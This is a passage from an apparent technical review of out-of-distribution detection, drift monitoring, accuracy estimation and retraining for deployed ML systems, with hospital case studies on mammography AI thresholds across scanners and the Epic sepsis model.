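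Bomatter and Gouk offer two explanations for the conflict. First, photograph benchmarks mostly contain new kinds of object, whereas their altered recordings came from the same patients with the same diagnoses. Second, benchmark rules often let researchers tune detectors on foreign data. The tuning explanation looks weak for the simplest detectors, since Lee and Kang found that choosing a single constant on OpenOOD's designated foreign dataset did not inflate the results. The difference in the kind of change is probably more important. A classifier may be as confident about a recording with two swapped channels as about the original, even though its answer has become unreliable.

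A detector's performance also depends on the subject of the images. *SABRE* (2026) reports that the energy score has an AUROC of 0.985 on one set of natural photographs but 0.436 on one set of tissue slides, where it tended to rate foreign images as more familiar than the familiar ones. The Mahalanobis distance remained effective on the slides. A pathology laboratory therefore can't rely on results from photographs to choose a detector.

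Krumpl and colleagues found that a detector's performance with one network is not a reliable guide to its performance with another, even when both were trained on the same photographs. The particular pairing of network and detector accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, much more than the network or the detector did alone. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal activity before computing the energy, ranked highest on average but was mediocre with some networks. GRAM, which uses statistics from layers throughout the network, ranked second and was more consistent across networks. Several detectors worked best or nearly best with the standard version of ResNet-50, probably because their inventors had developed them on it.

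They also tested the common belief that more accurate classifiers are better detectors. Detection improved with accuracy until accuracy reached 76%, the level of the standard version, then declined slightly (a rank correlation of −0.08). Developers therefore can't count on extra accuracy to improve detection.

### Apple leaves

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (May 2026), Shah got good results from a classifier by training it on foreign images. Shah trained a network to sort photographs of apple leaves into healthy leaves and four diseases, and tested whether detectors could recognise cars, textures and flowers as foreign. Three of the methods below also used 1,600 varied foreign images in training, none from the test sets.

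| Method | Foreign images in training | AUROC, cars | AUROC, textures | AUROC, flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | None | 0.482 | 0.775 | 0.415 |
| Energy | None | 0.516 | 0.777 | 0.404 |
| Outlier exposure | 1,600 | 0.873 | 0.933 | 0.826 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 1,600 | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.952 |
| Extra class for foreign images | 1,600 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Without foreign images in training, the classifier was no better than guessing at telling a car from an apple leaf. This result and the tiny difference between softmax and energy both agree with Li and colleagues. Fine-tuning then made the energy score useful. In one example, a diseased leaf had an energy of −9.4 and a flower −1.4. The original network had assigned the same flower to one of its leaf classes with almost complete confidence. Average accuracy across the five leaf classes fell only from 93.4% to 92.3%.

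The last row seems to contradict the experiment with keyboards and porcupines, in which an extra class failed on hamsters. Shah leaves the extra-class method out of his ranking as an unrealistic upper bound, but it used the same 1,600 images as outlier exposure and energy-based fine-tuning, so anyone who can use those methods could also use it. The results more likely differ because Shah's foreign images were varied, while Li and colleagues used only cups and skyscrapers.

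Shah's test was also easier because all the familiar images came from one collection of close-up leaf photographs. The network could have learned to recognise that style of photograph and reject everything else. Shah did not test pear leaves or apple leaves with a sixth disease, which an orchard's camera is more likely to capture. Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10%. That loss would appear on blurred or badly lit leaves, but Shah did not measure accuracy on those.

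Shah also measured how far each image's features were from those of the nearest training leaves. In the original network, this distance separated flowers from leaves with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.415 for the softmax score in his main results and 0.58 in a later comparison. The features contained much information that the outputs had lost. So when softmax fails on a task, another detector built on the same classifier may still work, although in the dog test the features didn't help either.

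### Unfamiliar inputs and likely errors

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying unfamiliar inputs, while failure prediction means identifying inputs the model is likely to get wrong. These can be different inputs, because a model can handle an unfamiliar input correctly, and most of its mistakes may come from familiar ones. For example, a digit reader might correctly read a seven with a crossbar even if it has never seen one, but it will often misread a loop halfway between a zero and a six, which is a familiar kind of image.

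Krumpl and colleagues show how much detecting a network's errors differs from detecting foreign images. On familiar images alone, softmax separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85, while GRAM scored 0.50, no better than guessing. But GRAM separated foreign images from familiar ones equally well whether the network had classified the familiar images correctly or not (0.897 in both cases). Softmax dropped from 0.907 to 0.677 when the network had misclassified the familiar images, because it gives hard familiar images much the same scores as foreign ones. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also notes that methods designed for OOD detection generally do worse at predicting errors.

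For this reason *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls for tests of the whole system on familiar and foreign inputs together. Bomatter and Gouk ran one. Their system declined to answer if SITN flagged the recording, if the softmax score implied less than a 60% chance of being right, or both. They tried it on ordinary recordings and on a mixture in which half were altered copies with the wrong sampling rate:

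| Reason for declining | Ordinary: answered | Ordinary: accuracy | Mixture: answered | Mixture: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Flagged by SITN | 98.5% | 80.8% | 49.5% | 80.7% |
| Low softmax score | 88.1% | 83.8% | 89.2% | 69.3% |
| Either | 86.9% | 84.1% | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Softmax helped with ordinary recordings but barely with altered ones, and the reverse was true of SITN. These figures imply that the softmax rule accepted about 90% of the altered recordings, and that the classifier was right on only about 55% of those. The rule was supposed to accept only cases where the classifier had at least a 60% chance of being right, but the researchers had calculated those chances on ordinary recordings, and they did not hold for altered ones.

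However, half is an extreme share of foreign inputs. If only 1 recording in 1,000 had the wrong sampling rate, those recordings would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.03 percentage points, and only about 6% of SITN's alarms would be correct. The softmax rule would still raise accuracy by about 3 points by declining 12% of cases.

Failure prediction is therefore the better starting point for a deployer who mainly wants fewer mistakes and rarely receives foreign inputs. OOD detection is worth adding when a single foreign input could do serious harm, or when a new machine could make every recording foreign at once, though in the second case tests on many inputs together may detect the change sooner. OOD detection is also more useful when foreign inputs belong to none of the known classes, because every answer is then wrong. When foreign inputs are familiar things in an altered form, the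 network may be able to handle them, and each alarm then sends a person a case that the system would have got right. Li and colleagues think many users would rather have a network that handles noisy images and images from other hospitals than one that raises an alarm about them.

### What counts as unfamiliar to a model trained on the web

Researchers don't agree on a precise definition of a foreign input, as Ming and colleagues note, although it is easy to say what is foreign to a network trained on cats, aeroplanes and trucks. In most benchmarks, an input is foreign if it belongs to none of the known classes, while Bomatter and Gouk counted any recording made or processed differently from the training recordings.

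Text models without classes need another definition of an unfamiliar input. Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *AP-OOD*, call a text foreign if its probability under the training distribution is below some small limit. This definition works reasonably well for a model with a narrow training set, such as one trained to summarise BBC news articles. Such a model may respond to a CNN article with "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. The usual method averages the features of all the words in a text and computes the Mahalanobis distance of the average, but averaging can hide a few very unusual words. Hofmann and colleagues' method learns which words to give more weight. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar texts, it accepted 4.7% of foreign texts on the summarising task, down from 27.8% for the best earlier method. On a translation task it still accepted 70.4%, down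 from 77.1%.

The definition stops being useful for a model trained on a large part of the web, because almost any topic and style will have appeared in the training data. Li and colleagues tested a very large image network trained on internet-scale data, and even the oracle had an error of at least 5% in separating ImageNet's classes from ImageNet-OOD. But "foreign" meant only that an object was outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the network may have trained on many images of it. The test therefore measured how well the network's features distinguish one list of objects from others, not whether the network can recognise something new.

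Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, accept that web-scale training blurs the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so they detect inputs outside the scope chosen by the deployer instead. For a bank's assistant, a request for a poem is out of scope even if the model trained on many poems, and a mortgage question is in scope even if it is written in a rare dialect. Their detector records which internal features are active in each layer of a language model as it processes in-scope texts. It flags a request if the active features change from layer to layer in a way that is unusual for those texts.

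Detection worked better when the out-of-scope texts came from quite different sources than when they differed from the in-scope texts only in topic. With the smaller of two models, performance fell sharply on a dataset that divides customers' requests into 150 narrow types, probably because the model's internal features were too coarse to tell the types apart.

Defining the boundary by scope is practical because staff can label requests without knowing anything about the training data. But the boundary is then no longer tied to reliability, since a model may answer an out-of-scope request correctly and get an in-scope one wrong. The bank would still need a separate way to predict errors on the questions about mortgages.

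## Experiments on detecting drift across many inputs

A change can be obvious in a batch of inputs even when every single input looks normal. Suppose the darkness of an office's scans has averaged 100 on some scale, with a standard deviation of 20, and a new scanner lowers the average to 96. Scans with a darkness of 96 were common before, so a detector that scores one image at a time would not flag them. But the average of 400 scans has a standard error of $20/\sqrt{400} = 1$, so an average of 96 is four standard errors below normal, which almost never happens by chance.

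Drift monitoring applies this idea to a running system. Engineers can test its inputs, its outputs, or the correct answers if these arrive later.

### Comparing inputs

A two-sample test compares recent inputs with a reference sample from before installation. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both samples came from the same distribution, and engineers raise an alarm when the p-value is below a limit such as 5%. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares one measurement, such as an image's darkness. For every possible value, it compares the share of old images below that value with the share of new ones, and uses the largest gap. To raise an alarm at the 5% level, the gap has to exceed about 19 percentage points with 100 images in each sample, or about 1.9 points with 10,000 in each.

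Images have hundreds of measurements, so engineers who test each one separately must divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). They can also test all the measurements at once with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar inputs are within each sample with how similar they are across the two samples.

Banks often monitor credit models with the population stability index instead. They sort the inputs or scores into bins and compare the old share $e_i$ in each bin with the new share $a_i$:

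$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (a_i - e_i)\ln(a_i/e_i).$$

By convention, an index below 0.1 counts as stable and one above 0.25 as a large change. These limits are not based on accuracy. In the earlier example, the office's system misread 1% of dark scans and 10% of faint ones. If faint scans rise from 10% to 20% of the total, the index is 0.08, which counts as stable, but the error rate rises from 1.9% to 2.8%. The limits also don't adjust for sample size. With ten bins and a batch of 100, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09.

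Input tests can detect covariate shift, and label shift if the classes look different from one another. They cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, such as the swapped codes on the housing form when half of households own their homes.

### Comparing outputs

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, ran the experiment that most later work builds on. They altered the test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10 by adding noise, rotating images or removing some of one class, and counted how often each test noticed. The best method overall ignored the pixels. It ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of the ten softmax probabilities from an ordinary classifier. These are the detection rates at the 5% level:

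| Test | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax outputs, all shifts | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Softmax outputs, small shifts | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Softmax outputs, large shifts | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |
| Raw pixels, all shifts | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |

Shifts were also hard to detect when they affected few images. With 100 images, the softmax test detected 64% of shifts that affected every image but only 25% of those that affected one image in ten. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) also found that larger batches generally help with satellite photographs, though the improvement varied widely between networks and tests.

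Rabanser and colleagues' tests also detected a difference between MNIST's own training and test sets, even though the dataset's creators had mixed the data to remove such differences. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right. This had no noticeable effect on accuracy, and with enough data a test will find many differences like it.

A hospital can monitor an AI product's outputs one patient at a time. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this on past chest X-rays from two NHS trusts, using two commercial AI products. From each patient's age and sex, they estimated the normal chance that the product would report a given finding. They then used a cumulative sum chart to add up the evidence that the odds of a report had doubled. If the normal chance is 10%, a positive report adds $\ln(2/1.1) =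 0.60$ to the total and a negative one subtracts 0.10, so the total tends to fall in normal conditions and climb if the odds have doubled. They used another chart to detect a halving of the odds.

The charts showed few changes. Nobody had introduced a known fault, so the study shows that a hospital can run such charts but not that the charts would catch a failure. The results cover only one trust, because the researchers collected the other trust's data after the platform's 30-day storage limit had passed. Even a correct alarm would not show whether pneumonia had become more common or the product had begun to over-report it.

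### Harmful and harmless drift

Alarms on harmless shifts waste staff time, so recent experiments count them as errors. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, compared 16 detectors on 14 datasets. The models they monitored, TabPFN and TabICL, are pretrained on millions of artificial tables and take the labelled rows of a new table as part of their input. The researchers called a shift harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. Each batch had 128 inputs. Averaged over the seven shifts in each group, some of the results were:

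| Detector | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test (MMD) | 94% | 83% |
| Softmax confidence | 95% | 55% |
| Two-sample test on softmax outputs | 88% | 53% |
| CALD, with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD, with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

On one income dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, but MMD and softmax confidence both raised an alarm on every batch.

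CALD, the researchers' own method, briefly retrains the last part of the model to contradict its own answers on the new batch while staying right on a set of familiar, labelled cases. These goals conflict if the new inputs resemble the familiar ones, and the model gets worse on the familiar cases. If the new inputs are very different, the model can meet both goals, so CALD raises the alarm when the loss on the familiar cases is unusually small.

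CALD's lead over plain softmax confidence is modest on these averages. The researchers chose one of its settings for each dataset using known shifted data, though they report that a fixed setting performs about as well on average. They also define "harmless" generously. Two of the seven shifts they counted as harmless lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points, and many deployers would want an alarm for those.

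Nguyen and colleagues also explain why no monitor of this kind can be perfect. If the correct answer for each input stays the same, accuracy changes only when inputs move into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. But a test on the inputs reacts to movement anywhere, and finding that region requires knowing the correct answers.

Measuring disagreement between models can detect drift with fewer inputs. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes D3M, a method that draws many versions of a network's last layer, all plausible given the training data. It raises an alarm if the largest disagreement between any of these versions and the installed network is greater than expected on familiar data. With 50 of the new CIFAR-10 images that Recht and colleagues collected, D3M detected the shift 74% of the time, compared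 with 12% for a test on the outputs. Detectron, an older disagreement method, detected it 83% of the time but needs access to the training data. The permitted false alarm rate was 10%. D3M's results varied a lot between runs on a smaller medical dataset.

### Estimating accuracy without correct answers

Engineers can also estimate accuracy directly instead of testing for change. If a system's confidence scores are true probabilities, their average is its expected accuracy. A system that gives three answers with confidences of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 should get 83% of such cases right. Neural networks tend to be overconfident, so engineers first adjust the scores until their average matches the measured accuracy on labelled data from the old setting. Another method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases scoring above it equals the system's accuracy on those cases. If the system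 was 98% accurate, 98% of old cases score above the threshold. The share of new cases that score above the same threshold is the estimate of the new accuracy.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, measured how far off such estimates are. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts the scores separately for each class, because networks trained on few examples of a class tend to be underconfident about it. Across 197 shifts in photographs and images of skin lesions, MOVAL's estimates of accuracy were off by 3.1 points on average, compared with 4.9 for the best earlier method. The average error was 15.8 points for sensitivity (19.4 for the best earlier method) and 24.1 points for positive predictive value (27.3). The researchers combined different methods for each task and measure, so the errors may be larger on a new task.

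An estimate that is typically 16 points off can't show whether sensitivity has fallen from 80% to 70%. A clinic therefore can't rely on these methods to tell how many cancers its system misses, even if their estimates of overall accuracy look good.

Deciding whether accuracy has fallen too far is easier than estimating it exactly. In *Suitability Filter*, Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025) trained a simple model to predict from a dozen confidence measures whether each answer was right, then compared the average prediction on old and new data. Their test starts from the assumption that accuracy has fallen too far, and approves the system only if there is strong evidence against this. A small batch therefore produces the result "inconclusive", whereas an ordinary drift test usually raises no alarm on a small batch, which is easy to mistake for a sign that the system still works.

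In nearly 29,000 experiments on satellite images, the filter never approved a network whose accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points. The experiments reused 46 sets of images and three trained networks in different combinations, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent experiments would be. The method is meant only for covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relationship between inputs and correct answers stays the same. Its guarantee also requires the predictions to be well calibrated on the new data, and checking this requires correct answers for some of that data.

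All these estimates fail when a system gives wrong answers with high confidence. The digit reader would be just as confident after the codes on the housing form were swapped, so the estimate would not change. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that estimates based only on a model's own outputs get worse as the data shift, and improves them by adding predictions from a large general model. But a general model without information about the new codes would make the same mistake.

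Finding out why the data changed also helps. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the data. They reproduce both on old data with known answers, then measure how each affects accuracy and how much a repair would recover. In tests with simulated faults, separating the two generally improved the estimates.

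### Waiting for outcomes

Correct answers can reveal every kind of shift, including concept shift, but a rare condition takes a long time to supply enough of them. Suppose a screening system had a sensitivity of $p_0 = 80\%$ and this falls to $p_1 = 70\%$. The number of people with the disease needed to detect the fall is about

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_0-p_1)^2} = \frac{(0.784 + 0.386)^2}{0.01} \approx 137.$$

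The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate and the 0.84 to 80% power, a four in five chance of detecting a fall of this size. If 8 in 1,000 people screened have cancer, a sample with 137 cancers requires about 17,000 screens.

| Fall in sensitivity | Cancers needed | Screens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 36 | 4,500 |
| 80% to 70% | 137 | 17,000 |
| 80% to 75% | 528 | 66,000 |

A clinic that screens 500 people a week would need 34 weeks to collect the number of screens in the middle row, and in that time the system would miss about 14 more cancers than before. Missed cancers may also be found only months or years later, when the patient has symptoms. The calculation also assumes that the original 80% is exact. If that figure comes from a sample as small as the new one, each period needs about 290 cancers, or 37,000 screens.

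Output monitoring is much faster. By the same formula, the clinic needs about 3,200 screens to notice that a system has begun to flag 5% of people instead of 4%. The clinic would then know that something had changed, but not whether the system was missing more cancers.

Doctors' agreement with the system is another quick but weak substitute. In the study by Luis and colleagues, readers at one of the two trusts accepted the products' findings more and more often over ten sessions. The products had not changed and the cases were a random sample, so the readers had probably become less critical.

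A small number of correct answers can go further when combined with unlabelled data. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, have a second model label the recent inputs and use human labels to correct its bias. Suppose the deployed model's error rate on 1,500 images is 6% according to the second model's labels. On another 100 images that people have labelled, the second model's labels give an error rate of 5%, but the true rate is 8%. The corrected estimate is $6 + (8 - 5) = 9\%$. The correction works however bad the second model is, but a better one makes the estimate more precise.

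They tested this on CIFAR-10 images with slowly increasing noise, with one human label and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The average error rate since the start crossed the permitted limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760, a monitor with only the human labels did so at about step 800, and a monitor without labels never did. Because the average included the earlier, better results, the current error rate had passed the limit well before step 600.

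### False alarms from frequent tests

A test's 5% false alarm rate applies to a single use. If an office runs the test on a new batch every week and nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52}$, or 93%. Monitoring many things at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. A hospital with 20 independent charts, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm over the period, has a 64% chance of at least one.

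With the Bonferroni correction, each of 52 weekly tests would use a limit of about 0.1%, and the number of cancers in the screening example would rise from 137 to about 290. Zhang and colleagues instead use bounds that hold at all steps simultaneously, so engineers can check the results as often as they like. These bounds are wider than ordinary ones, which delays the alarm. To keep the delay short, they allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole run. A hospital that wanted a 5% chance would have to wait longer for an alarm.

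### Systems that change their own results

Recorded outcomes can also give a misleading picture of a system's accuracy if people act on its output. In an invented example, 125 patients at a hospital would die without extra treatment. A model flags 200 patients, including 100 of those 125, so its sensitivity is 80% and its positive predictive value is 50%. Doctors treat everyone it flags and save 60 of the 100. The records then show 40 deaths among flagged patients and 25 among the others, which gives a sensitivity of 62% and a positive predictive value of 20%. The model is as accurate as before, but both figures are lower because treatment prevented deaths that it had correctly predicted.

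The bias can go the other way when alerts determine who gets tested. If doctors look for a disease only in flagged patients, they find few of the cases among the rest, and the model's measured sensitivity will be too high. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes a related problem with software that reports normal X-rays without a radiologist. The usual audits look for discrepancies in radiologists' reports, so they are no longer available. The article suggests that radiologists re-read a random sample of the images the software called normal. By the rule of three, if they found no missed abnormalities in 300 such images, we could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the "normal" reports are wrong.

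### How fast accuracy declines

A widely repeated figure is that 91% of machine learning models get worse with time. It comes from *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), which used past records and did not study deployed systems. The researchers trained four standard kinds of model on a year of data from each of 32 datasets, then compared the models' errors at the time of training with their errors on later data. Errors grew in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. But 26 of the 32 datasets were flight delays at American airports or share prices, and all the models predicted quantities such as minutes of delay. The 91% also doesn't show how much worse the models got. Some kept almost the same error for years, while others failed suddenly after a year of good results, even on the same data.

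How quickly a model loses accuracy depends heavily on the task, so a general figure for how long models last would be of little use. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) tested a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on the Stack Exchange forums. Its AUROC fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45, worse than guessing, within 52 weeks. Nguyen and colleagues used D3M to monitor a hospital model that predicts deaths within 14 days. That model was trained on data from before 2018 and lost little or no accuracy in the half-years that followed.

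### Retraining

Retraining on recent data helps most when the old rule no longer holds and new correct answers are available. The forum classifier's AUROC jumped after each quarterly retraining and stayed well above that of a version trained only once. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied 143,049 patients at seven hospitals and found that, during the COVID-19 pandemic, updating a model whenever a monitor detected drift worked better than leaving it unchanged. The size of the benefit is unclear, because the AUROC gain of 0.44 given in a review, *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, is hard to believe. Even a model that started no better than guessing, at 0.5, would have to reach 0.94.

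Retraining on a fixed schedule is reasonable if accuracy declines steadily. Suppose errors cost an office an extra \$100 a month after one month, \$200 a month after two, and so on, and retraining costs \$5,000 and restores the original accuracy. With $T$ months between retrainings, the average monthly cost is $50T + 5000/T$, which is lowest at $T = 10$. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) covers the harder case where the rate of decline is unknown. Its method forecasts the accuracy of the current model and possible future ones, and accounts for the uncertainty in those forecasts.

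Retraining can also make a system worse. If the drift comes from a fault in the data, such as a scanner that cuts off the edge of each form, a new model will learn from the damaged images and may fail once someone repairs the scanner. In the invented hospital, most flagged patients survive. A model retrained on the hospital's records could learn that these patients' symptoms are not dangerous and stop flagging patients whom treatment would save.

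Smaller adjustments carry a similar risk. When only the frequency of a disease has changed, staff can correct the model's probabilities without retraining it, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) points out that this correction assumes no other shift has occurred. If the real cause is a new scanner, the correction can make the probabilities less accurate. Fully automatic adaptation was no safer when Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of TabPFN designed to cope with drift, using their 14 datasets. All seven harmful shifts remained harmful, and accuracy got measurably worse on three of the datasets.

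A retrained network also needs new stress tests, for the reasons D'Amour and colleagues gave. An office can run the old and new versions side by side on the same recent cases and have people check the ones where they disagree. If the versions disagree on 2% of 10,000 cases, checking those 200 is enough to show which version made fewer errors on the whole batch, because on every other case both are right or both are wrong.

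## Trials and prospective studies in hospitals

Tests on old cases measure how accurate a system would have been, but not whether patients do better once staff start using it. A randomised trial tests this most directly, because it assigns patients by chance to care with or without the system. Both groups attend the same clinics in the same months, so a difference between them comes from the system or from luck. A cheaper option is to run the system on new patients as they arrive and compare its output with what later happens to them. If staff can't see the output, this is called a silent study, and it measures accuracy without affecting care.

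### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest trial of a narrow system so far is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned in 2021 and 2022 to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

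The software, Transpara 1.7, scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the images. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026), one radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software never cleared or recalled a woman by itself, so MASAI tested radiologists working with the software and doesn't show how well it would perform alone.

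The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, those that screening did not find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. These cancers are discovered regardless of the software's score. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women against 93. The ratio is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The protocol required the researchers to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they narrowly did, since the upper limit of the interval is an 18% increase. The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

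Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so it can rise even if interval cancers do not fall. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel's position paper, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.0 without. About two thirds of the gain in sensitivity comes from these 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000, and the rest from a small drop in interval cancers.

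Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers at the start, so most of the extra cancers found with AI support would presumably have turned up at a later screening or never caused symptoms. The panel thinks the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The next round of screening would be a good test, since radiologists should then find fewer cancers in the group that had AI support.

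AI support also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If workload means the number of readings, about 12% of examinations had a second reader. A radiologist still looked at a cancer that the software had scored as a 3, which limited the harm from a wrong score. This protection is weaker if a low score makes the radiologist less careful.

### A threshold set on old images

Google's mammography system is meant to replace the second of the two readers in British screening. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first tested it on the records of 115,973 women, most of them screened by five National Health Service (NHS) services in 2015 and 2016. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low because they are based on every cancer that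 doctors found in the following 39 months, including some that may not have been visible at the time of screening.

Specificity was 94.3% for the system and 95.2% for the first reader. The drop was within the study's limit of 5 percentage points, but that limit is generous for screening, where nearly everyone is healthy. A drop from 95.2% to 90.2% would have doubled the number of healthy women recalled for further tests. The actual drop raised that number by about a fifth.

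The researchers then ran the system silently at 12 London sites belonging to two of the services, between November 2023 and February 2024. They had set a threshold for each service using its old images. After about two weeks they compared the system's recall rate with the first reader's, and reset the thresholds:

| | Service 1: system | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: system | Service 2: first reader |
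|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from old images | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| Threshold after reset | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

The AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new images. The system still ranked the mammograms as well as before, but the shift had made its threshold useless, as can happen with fainter scans of digits. Someone who monitored only the AUROC would not have noticed that the system was recalling two to three times as many women as the radiologists did.

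The researchers wanted the system's recall rate to be at most 2 points above the first reader's. After the threshold was reset, the system barely met that target at service 1, but at service 2 the gap was still more than 5 points.

The AUROC of 0.98 also calls for some caution, because the live study included only 73 cancers, all found by ordinary screening. Nobody followed up cancers that only the system flagged, so the study counted them as false alarms, and it didn't count cancers that both the system and the radiologists missed. The figure therefore mainly shows that the system still gave high scores to cancers that radiologists could find.

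One likely cause of the shift was a newer model of X-ray machine. In the old data, the system had recalled 10.9% of women imaged on this model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older model from the same manufacturer. But the newer machine accounted for only 4,692 of the old examinations, compared with 77,840 for the older one, so its higher recall rate barely showed in the overall rate. The machine may not fully explain the shift, because human readers had also become more selective since 2016 and the mix of patients varied a lot from week to week.

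The team caught the problem within two weeks because recall rates are available immediately. The first readers also served as a control, because these radiologists should have recalled more women too if more of the women had had cancer.

In the planned workflow, radiologists would review any case on which the system and the first reader disagreed, so a bad threshold would immediately have taken up more of their time. Even with the retrospective study's thresholds, Kelly and colleagues' simulation had 60% more of these reviews, though total reading time fell by 32%.

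### One program on three X-ray machines

In London the scores drifted upwards and caused false alarms. In Switzerland, another company's software gave scores that were too low on one machine, which is more dangerous. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran ProFound AI on 22,673 past mammograms from a single screening programme that used machines from three manufacturers. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100. The researchers looked for the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all the machines together and then for each one:

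| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score, all mammograms | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers found at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Share flagged at the common threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity at that threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

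With the common threshold, the software missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on Philips images, but only 4 of the 82 they had found on images from the other two machines. If a clinic had chosen its threshold using Siemens images alone, the software would have missed more than half of the cancers on Philips images. Staff might not have noticed for a long time, because getting too few alarms would not have added to their work.

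An executive at the software company told the researchers that most of the training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The licence nevertheless covered all three machines in the study, and the screening programme did not know beforehand that the scores differed.

Blum and colleagues consider the software's performance on the Philips machine poor even with a threshold chosen for that machine, and suggest that some programmes may have to stop using AI on certain machines. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the scores differ. There were only 35 cancers on Philips images, including two that doctors found in the year after screening, so the sensitivity of 77.1% could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 90%. The method of choosing thresholds also gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight, and on the Philips machine it picked a threshold with the highest specificity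 of the three. A lower threshold would probably have caught more cancers but also raised more false alarms. The sum of sensitivity and specificity was only about 5 to 6 points lower than on the other machines, well within the margin of error.

The researchers also chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, so the results for all three machines look slightly better than they would on new patients.

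### Two versions of a sepsis alarm

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and patients are more likely to survive if doctors treat it early. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score from each patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

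The first version of the Epic sepsis model did badly in independent tests. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston that used Epic's recommended threshold. The model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases within the six hours before they began, and 7.6% of its alerts were correct. In half of the cases with both sepsis and an alert, the alert came after the sepsis had started. An earlier study of admitted patients had found that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

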